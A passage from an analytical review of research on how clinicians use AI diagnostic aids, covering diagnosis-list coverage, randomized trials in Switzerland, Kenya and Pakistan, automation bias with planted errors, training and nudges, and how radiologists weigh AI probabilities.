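The neutral versions produced shorter lists with a larger share of plausible diagnoses, which made them look more like a clinician's. But those lists also left out more of the most likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones that a clinician should not miss. Even with the original wording, the models' coverage of these two groups was much worse than the general plausibility of their suggestions would lead a reader to expect.

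Other language models drew up the reference diagnoses, and physicians checked samples of the models' judgments. "Coverage" in this study therefore means agreement with other models' choice of diagnoses, not how often a list contained a confirmed diagnosis.

In a pilot test with a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, Li and colleagues also added a user's belief that contradicted the model's usual answer, and the model's answers shifted in response. If a clinician types "I think this is pneumonia" and then finds pneumonia on the list, the agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the question had not mentioned pneumonia.

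### Joining lists from several programs

Using more than one program can raise coverage. In *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators*, Harada, Tomiyama and colleagues (2023) tested this with three programs, none of them a modern language model, for 103 patients whom a Japanese hospital admitted within 30 days of an outpatient visit. They started with the ten suggestions from an AI history-taking system. Two physicians then separately entered each patient's history into Isabel Pro and a free Japanese tool, and took the top ten suggestions from each.

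| | Entries | Coverage, all patients | Common diseases | Uncommon diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking system alone | 10 | 46% | 58% | 26% |
| Three lists joined | up to 30 | 65% | 76% | 46% |
| Three lists merged into a top ten | 10 | 52% | 63% | 32% |
| Only diagnoses on all three lists | up to 10 | 14% | 18% | 8% |

For the merged top ten, a diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. A diagnosis in second place on two lists therefore tied with one in first place on a single list. Merging the lists this way kept the result short but lost most of the added coverage, and the remaining gain was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

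Joining the lists changes how a clinician should divide up the probability. With the single list, the correct diagnosis was missing for 54% of patients, so the residual should average 54%. With the joined list, the residual should average 35%, and the other 65% is split among many more diagnoses. The average entry on the single list had a 4.6% chance of being correct, and on a joined list of 25 entries it would have a 2.6% chance. A clinician who gives each new diagnosis the attention it would get on a short list will assign too much probability to the list as a whole, as support theory predicts.

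Overlap between lists was more useful for judging whether a list contained the correct diagnosis than for selecting diagnoses. The history-taking system's list contained the correct diagnosis 20% of the time when it shared no diagnoses with one other program's list, and 78% of the time when it shared five. A clinician could therefore reserve a large probability for unlisted diagnoses when two programs' lists differ, and a much smaller one when they largely overlap. This rule may work less well for two language models, because models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

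Isabel Pro's coverage was 41% in this study, compared with a pooled 89% in a 2016 review. The review combined studies that defined a correct list in different ways, and the physicians in Japan had only a patient questionnaire to work from. A product's published coverage may therefore be a poor guide to its coverage for a particular clinic's patients.

### A diagnosis generator in Swiss emergency departments

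*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports on DDX-BRO, a randomized trial with real patients that also used Isabel Pro. Four emergency departments alternated in random order between periods with and without the program. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, all of which have many possible causes. During periods with the program, junior doctors entered each patient's findings right after the history and examination and received a list of possible diagnoses.

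The main outcome was any of four signs that the diagnosis might have gone wrong: the patient died, sought unplanned medical care or received a different diagnosis within 14 days, or moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care within a day. At least one of these occurred in 18% of patients in each group (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30).

Diagnoses changed slightly less often with the program (7% vs. 9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Unplanned care within a week was more common with the program (10% vs. 7%, p = 0.03), but this was one of many secondary outcomes, and the difference had nearly disappeared by two weeks.

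The doctors' records show no broadening of the differential, although the trial's full name refers to it. Doctors recorded only a main diagnosis for 79% of patients with the program and 78% without it, and two or more additional diagnoses for about 9% and 12%. These figures come from the end of the visit, after tests had ruled conditions out, so doctors may have considered more possibilities earlier. If they did, it had little effect on testing, since rates of CT scans, ultrasound and blood tests were similar in the two groups.

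Doctors consulted the program for all but 40 of the 559 patients, so lack of use does not explain the result. Hautz and colleagues point out that a senior doctor discussed every case and may have caught errors that a list would otherwise have prevented. Many errors in emergency care also happen because nobody has collected an important finding, which means it can't be entered into the program.

The outcome measure could also have hidden a modest benefit. Other doctors reviewed the records of 100 patients and found a missed diagnostic opportunity in 54% of those with the main outcome and 4% of those without it. If a list prevented a quarter of the missed opportunities among patients with the outcome, the outcome rate would fall from 18% to about 16%, a change too small for the trial to detect reliably.

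Hautz and colleagues left for a separate report how often the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Without that figure, the null result could mean either that the lists had little influence on doctors, or that they helped when they contained the correct diagnosis and hurt when they did not, as the averages from the Japanese experiment suggest.

### Alerts instead of lists in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language-model tool called AI Consult that checks the record at each stage of the visit, including the diagnosis, as the clinician fills it in. A green checkmark means the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red alert opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician must enter a diagnosis, and the tool comments on it without offering a ranked list of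 alternatives.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, to about half of its clinical officers, chosen at random. Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya and have three years of training and a year's internship. Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing whether the clinical officer had used the tool.

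In the main study period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), and treatment errors were 13% less common. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies a fall from about 35% of visits to 29%. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which was not a statistically significant difference.

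The error rates depend on what clinicians wrote down, so a tool that prompts for missing details can improve the record more than the care. Two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The effect also depended on getting clinicians to respond to the alerts. During the first month, diagnostic errors were only 6% less common with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the tool ran without showing its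 alerts.

The colors gave real but limited information about whether a diagnosis was wrong. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. The odds of an error were about 3.3 times as high after red as after green. By the raters' standard, a clinician who took the green checkmark to mean that the diagnosis was sound would be wrong in about one visit in five. Like trusting a list too much to be complete, trusting the checkmark this way can lead to what automation research calls omission errors.

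A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, examined whether the tool improved patients' health. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

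Experts again rated the records more highly when clinicians had the tool. The odds of a more favorable rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says the tool helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant that she would have missed on any other day. But failures were so rare that better diagnoses would have had to prevent a large share of them to produce a clear difference.

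The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included every fully followed alert, clinicians ignored the advice or only partly followed it in at least 521 of them. In this trial, which offered no incentives to use the tool, clinicians seem to have relied on its alerts too little far more often than too much.

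### Accuracy gains and probability judgments

None of these trials reports the probabilities clinicians gave to individual diagnoses, so none can show whether lists or alerts left clinicians better calibrated. Accuracy can improve while calibration worsens, or the reverse. In the case-conference study, physicians' lists contained the correct diagnosis 31% of the time before they used AMIE and 52% afterward. On cases like these, a well-calibrated physician would give an average probability of 69% to the correct diagnosis being missing from their list before seeing AMIE's suggestions, and 48% after.

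Physicians in the study said they felt more confident in their lists after using AMIE, and on average their lists had improved. But the accuracy figures would be the same whether the physicians' estimate of the chance that the correct diagnosis was missing from their list fell from 69% to 48% or to 15%. If it fell to 15%, they would have become more accurate but badly overconfident, and might have stopped looking for unlisted diseases in the half of cases where the answer was still missing. The researchers could have distinguished these possibilities by asking each physician for that estimate before and after using AMIE.

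Recording what clinicians do can't replace asking them that question, because an estimate can change without crossing a treatment threshold. If a clinical officer in Nairobi considered a red alert and rightly left the prescription unchanged, the record would look the same as if the officer had never read the alert.

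## Physicians trained in AI who were given wrong advice

In the later Nairobi trial, clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. One proposed safeguard against following bad advice is to teach physicians how AI systems work and where they fail.

Training in AI could make physicians warier of everything an AI suggests, or it could help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If they only became warier, they would also reject more right suggestions. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and physicians accept 90% of its suggestions, whether right or wrong. If a course lowers acceptance to 70% for both, they accept four fewer wrong suggestions but also 16 fewer right ones, some of which they would not have thought of themselves. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so physicians need to get better at telling the two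 apart.

### Errors planted in half of the cases

Qazi and colleagues gave wrong advice to AI-trained physicians in the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published as a preprint in 2025 and later in *NEJM AI*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

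The physicians could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case, along with their usual references. Half had the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's public record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

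Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), from Lahore University of Management Sciences, sets out a scoring plan that closely resembles the one Goh and colleagues used in their GPT-4 trial. Most of the points are for the findings cited and the next steps proposed. Only two points, out of a total that is probably 23, are for the top diagnosis, so Qazi and colleagues also reported how often that diagnosis was right.

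| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given flawed advice must have chosen the correct top diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, 29 percentage points below the other group.

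If the 30% of physicians who never consulted the model lost nothing, the loss among the rest was larger, at about 41 points, which would leave them right about half the time. This is a rough estimate from 22 physicians per group, but it suggests that wrong advice misled many of the physicians who read it and that many others resisted it.

The trial recorded answers, not probabilities, so it cannot show how sure the misled physicians were of the planted diagnoses.

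### The same errors from a person

Wrong information might have this effect whatever its source. The physicians' scores might have fallen just as far if a senior colleague had made the same subtle mistakes, and that drop would not be called automation bias.

The trial's data cannot resolve this objection, because no group received the same errors from a human adviser. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

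Physicians were clearly much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI. The label made no significant difference to accuracy, though the estimates do not rule out a moderate effect. When given wrong advice twice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians made the wrong diagnosis both times. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not measurably reduce how often they followed wrong advice.

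These results support the objection, at least for short pieces of advice about X-rays. A language model can also write a long, fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which might persuade physicians more than a brief note. To test this, researchers would need to give two groups the same argument and tell one group that it came from a colleague.

Even if the source of the advice makes no difference, physicians may have relied on it more than its reliability warranted, though the evidence is mixed. Half of the recommendations in the treatment group contained an error, but the physicians received no feedback that would have shown them this. A physician who had found ChatGPT-4o right nine times in ten had good reason to accept a plausible suggestion. The better evidence of overreliance is that many physicians missed errors that a trained doctor could have caught using the information in the cases.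 But the errors were designed to be subtle, so missing one is weaker evidence than the failure of Lyell's students to check an alert against a drug reference already on the screen.

### No group without advice, and none without training

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. A physician who adopts a planted error, but would have missed the diagnosis without AI too, scores worse than a colleague given correct advice but may score no worse than they would have with no advice.

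*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a companion trial by the same group, randomly gave some AI-trained physicians access to a language model, while the rest used conventional resources only. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. By the estimate above, physicians in the later trial scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors. If the two trials were comparable, those physicians did better with flawed advice than they would have without advice. The cases and participants may have differed too much for that conclusion, so a group without advice is needed to test it.

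Every physician in both trials had taken the training. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites the trial with planted errors as evidence that AI-literacy training "did not eliminate automation bias", and trained physicians did still follow wrong advice. But the trial cannot show whether the course reduced automation bias, increased it or had no effect, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. The trained physicians lost 14 points, and untrained ones might have lost 30 or only 10.

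The companion trial also did not measure the effect of AI education. Its abstract describes a critical need for it, but only access to the model was randomized. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to give it to some physicians and not others, then show both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. Comparing how often each group accepted the right advice and the wrong advice would show whether the course helped physicians tell the two apart or only made them warier of all advice.

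### Asking whether the answer is on the list

An on-screen question is a cheaper alternative to a course. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, published in 2024, tested one that is directly relevant to neglect of unlisted diagnoses. Twenty Japanese physicians each read 20 histories, each with a list of ten suggestions from the AI system used in the 2021 trial, and had three minutes per case to give up to three diagnoses. Half of the lists included the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the list contained the correct diagnosis.

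Physicians who saw the question included the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46.0% for those who did not see it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse with the question to 4 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The answers themselves show how well physicians could recognize an incomplete list:

| | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis missing |
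|---|---|---|
| Physician said it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
| Physician said it was missing | 13 | 36 |

Physicians recognized only 36 of the 100 incomplete lists. But when they said that the correct diagnosis was missing, it was missing 73% of the time (36 of 49), well above the 50% for all cases. When they said it was on the list, it was missing 42% of the time (64 of 151). A physician who believed the diagnosis was listed should therefore still have put the probability that it was missing at about 42%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

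At the end of the trial, all the physicians estimated how accurate the AI's lists were, which is close to estimating that residual. The typical estimate was 45% in the control group, near the true figure of 50%, and 72.5% among those who had answered the question for each case. These would correspond to residuals of 55% and 27.5%. With ten physicians in each group, the difference could be chance (p = 0.12), but it doesn't support the hope that the question would make physicians more cautious. Someone who has just answered yes to three-quarters of the cases might conclude that the lists are right about three-quarters of the time.

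Physicians who judged the list correctly also made more correct diagnoses than those who did not (54.5% against 20.8%). The researchers infer that more precise judgments about the AI could improve diagnostic accuracy. The relationship may run the other way, however, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can check whether it appears on the list. The researchers suggest asking a more specific question, such as which findings don't fit, and plan to tell physicians the system's accuracy in advance. Knowing how often the list includes the correct diagnosis would give physicians a starting estimate of the chance that it is missing, which the yes-or-no question did not.

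### Lectures and warnings

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained the most, although they had the most room to improve.

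Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both reported more influence from the AI than unaffected students did. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. But the students rated only how much the AI had influenced them, and those who had changed their rankings were right to report influence. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers could have asked each student how likely the new ranking was to be better than the old one. Every student heard the lecture, so the study cannot isolate its effect.

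Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, randomized the information people received, but none of their experiments used clinicians. Participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common in images of fictitious tissue samples, with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. The task was easy enough that participants could see the mistakes themselves.

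In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but students followed fewer wrong suggestions when the statement emphasized errors. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but participants with AI support still made more errors than a group that received the warning and worked without AI. That comparison shows harm relative to working alone, which the trial in Pakistan could not measure.

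Several clinical studies also found that people sometimes act on advice even when they doubt it or recognize what it gets wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside AI risk estimates. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainees still chose the correct risk category, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate 19.4% of the time. A course that tests only whether trainees can recognize an error would not show whether they still act on it.

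Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by contrast, mostly kept their first answer whether it was right or wrong. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they adopted the AI's answer only 10.0% of the time. A trial that gave these doctors only wrong advice would have made them look resistant to automation bias.

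### Practice with feedback

Physicians might learn to spot an AI's mistakes by seeing how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with an invented disease and treatment. An AI had supposedly classified patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to the treatment, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 patients and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The recovery rate was 70% for treated patients and 20% for untreated patients, whichever label they had.

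The physicians treated 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated, so the correct rating was zero. The average ratings were 67.6 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 47.2 for the others.

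The physicians' own treatment decisions made the false labels look true. Based on the averages from the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and 12 in the other, because the physician had treated fewer patients in the second group. To see that the treatment worked equally well in both groups, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which is much harder than remembering how many recovered.

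A similar problem could affect feedback about diagnosis lists. If clinicians seldom test for diseases that the AI leaves out, they will seldom find the ones it missed, and the list will seem more complete than it is. Feedback would have to include the patient's eventual diagnosis, obtained for example through later follow-up, even when nobody had looked for it at first.

Vinas and colleagues did not include a group without feedback, so their experiments show that feedback was not enough to correct the physicians' beliefs, but they can't show whether it had any effect. The task was also artificial. Physicians knew only a patient's label and had to learn from outcomes that depended partly on chance. Immediate feedback on whether a diagnosis was right would be easier to learn from.

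The order in which people see an AI's correct and incorrect suggestions might also affect how much they follow its advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No group saw errors at the start, so the experiment cannot show how much the early correct suggestions contributed to these results. Vicente and Matute cite other research in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less, but they warn that early failures can also make people too reluctant to use it.

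### Training that used the AI's readings

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, randomized the training itself. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 medical trainees learned to judge whether lung nodules on CT scans were malignant. All attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half, the workshop also showed an AI's outline of each nodule, its estimated probability of cancer and seven measured features. The trainees then classified 30 scans, half of each group with the AI's help.

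| Average result | No AI | AI in the workshop only | AI in the test only | AI in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.8% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 13.6 points | 10.2 points | 7.6 points | 6.2 points |

For the second row, the researchers converted each trainee's confidence ratings to a scale from 50% to 100% and compared the average with the trainee's accuracy. Trainees who had seen the AI's readings in the workshop were better calibrated by this measure, even when they later worked alone. But a trainee who was equally confident about every scan could score perfectly, so the measure does not show whether trainees knew which of their answers were wrong.

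Among trainees with AI help in the test, those who had also seen the AI in the workshop rejected right suggestions less often (15.5% against 22.8%) and wrong suggestions about equally often (65.5% against 66.7%). Seeing the AI in the workshop therefore made trainees better at telling good advice from bad, since they kept more of the good without accepting noticeably more of the bad. It did not help them catch more errors, but the AI was wrong on only five scans, too few to represent the mistakes it might make in practice.

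In another analysis, He and colleagues also found that the AI-trained group did reject wrong advice more often (81.2% against 70.5%). Here they counted the AI as calling a nodule malignant only when it gave a probability of at least 95%. Judging by the number of responses analyzed, this rule raises the number of wrong suggestions from five to 13. Most of the added wrong suggestions must be malignant nodules to which the AI had given a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who called one of these malignant agreed with the direction of the AI's estimate but was counted as rejecting its advice. This is therefore weak evidence that training helped people resist mistakes.

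The task had only two possible answers, and both were always visible. This kind of practice might teach clinicians when to believe an AI's estimate for a named disease, but it doesn't give them practice in thinking of a disease the AI never mentioned.

### Help with finding the wrong recommendations

After their first trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-screen cues could help trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three other language models.

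Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had the same training and saw the same errors, so the difference reflects the cues. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so on its own it can only raise or lower trust in general, while the traffic light can flag the particular recommendations that need checking.

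The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and another language model may easily detect a mistake that ChatGPT would not normally make. If several models leave out the same rare disease because it presents unusually, their combined rating could be green for a list that lacks the correct diagnosis.

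## Showing a probability beside each diagnosis

A traffic light rates the whole recommendation, but a clinician deciding what to test for needs to know how likely each diagnosis is. Many AI systems calculate a probability for every condition they consider and could show it on the list. The clinician could then compare each probability with a threshold for testing or treatment. But a probability will improve the clinician's own estimate only if it is accurate and the clinician combines it correctly with what they already know.

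### Radiologists who answered in probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, in which 227 professional radiologists gave probabilities with and without an AI's predictions. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group.

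The radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. For each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, they moved a slider to show how likely it was. Sometimes they had only the X-ray, and sometimes they also had the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities or both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray. The radiologists knew this and had studied its output for 50 example patients before they began.

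Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists for their own probabilities and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. A participating radiologist's error was the distance in percentage points between their probability and 100% if the finding was present, or 0% if it was absent. The main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

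CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their answers came no closer to the panel's verdicts. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The researchers estimated that combining a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the predictions contained useful information that the radiologists did not use.

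The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better with it if they had been unsure without it, and worse if they had been confident that the finding was absent. Someone who applied Bayes' theorem correctly would give an uninformative prediction no weight, so seeing it should not make them less accurate on average. The losses therefore suggest that the radiologists made mistakes when updating their probabilities.

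### Too little weight, and some evidence counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe these mistakes by adding two weights to Bayes' theorem:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who updates correctly has both weights equal to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that reflects only what the AI adds to their own reading. The researchers call it automation bias when b is larger than d, and automation neglect when b is smaller.

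The weight estimates come from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients both with and without the AI. About half waited at least two weeks between readings, and the rest always read without the AI first. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. With b at 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by nine multiplies them by only about 1.8, so by this measure the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

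The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both are often based on the same shadow on the X-ray, so the second opinion partly repeats the first. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model in which radiologists ignore this overlap fitted the data much better than either of two models in which they allow for it (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

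Suppose 10% of patients have a finding. After studying an X-ray, a radiologist puts the probability at 30%, and the AI also gives 30%. Considered alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the finding because it is three times the base rate, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But if the AI's figure is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw and adds no new information, the radiologist should stay at 30%.

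| How the radiologist treats the AI's 30% | Final probability |
|---|---|
| As a repeat of their own evidence | 30% |
| As new evidence, with the weights estimated in the experiment | 40% |
| As new evidence, with full weight | 62% |

In this example, the radiologist gives the AI little weight, which limits the harm from double counting. If they learned to trust the AI more but still overlooked the overlap, their estimate would move from 40% toward 62%, further from the right answer.

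The correct estimate can even be below 30%. If the AI usually gives a higher probability when such a shadow really is the finding, then 30% is evidence against it. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

The researchers also sorted individual assessments by how the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist, compared with how it would move someone who ignored the overlap:

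| Correct change, compared with the change that ignores overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Same direction, smaller | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel, which matches the lack of an average effect.

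Over-reliance alone does not explain these results. More skepticism might have reduced the radiologists' errors in the bottom two rows, but it would also have reduced the large gain in the top row, where they already moved too little toward the AI's assessment. They could not tell when that assessment contained information they did not already have. Clinicians who read a diagnosis list face the same difficulty if the AI worked from the notes they have just read or written.

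The exact weights depend on the model's assumptions, but b was below d in all three models. In the most detailed model that allows for overlap, b was 0.53. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. Radiologists differed widely, and 48% of them improved when they had the AI. Some participants were randomly offered a bonus for accurate probabilities, but it made no significant difference.

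Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's predictions. That recommendation assumes radiologists will keep making the same two mistakes, and the researchers suggest studying whether training or experience could correct them.

### Who gains, and what changes with use

Clinicians who have to weigh an AI's probability against their own should benefit from knowing how good their own judgment is. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested this with data from all 227 radiologists and the 15 findings that CheXpert scored. An answer counted as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

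Less accurate radiologists, who had more room to improve, gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more. Radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated in this sense gained an extra 0.49 percentage points (p = 0.026), about as much as the whole group's average gain.

However, the result depends on how calibration is measured. The measure used here, like the one in the lung-nodule trial, does not show whether people knew which of their answers were wrong. When Martin instead sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each bin, the association fell to 0.36 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The analysis also compares radiologists whose calibration already differed, so it cannot show that training in calibration would help them use AI.

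Radiologists may give an AI more weight as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, but overall the rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The drop could mean that they had learned when the software was right, that the software had improved, or that they had stopped checking it. Patient deaths did not change, but they are a crude measure of whether individual flags were correct.

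The software in that study gave a flag rather than a probability, so the study does not show how two years of seeing probabilities would affect clinicians' judgments. It does suggest that the weight of 0.26, measured among radiologists new to a particular tool, may change as they gain experience with it.

### Accurate and biased predictions for three diagnoses

CheXpert made its ordinary mistakes in the radiology experiment, whereas *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. For each patient, clinicians judged how likely it was that each of three conditions was a cause: pneumonia, heart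 failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have more than one cause.

Clinicians saw the first two cases without AI and the next six with a model's predictions, which came from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. The biased predictions relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, but the figures below are for those who did not.

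Clinicians were right in 73.0% of assessments without AI. The standard model raised that share by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). Because the cases without AI always came first, practice or fatigue could have affected both comparisons. The 14-point difference between the two models does not depend on those cases.

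The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. By the break-even formula used earlier for coverage, a tool that behaved like the biased model for some patients would have to behave like the standard model for about 80% of patients to leave accuracy unchanged.

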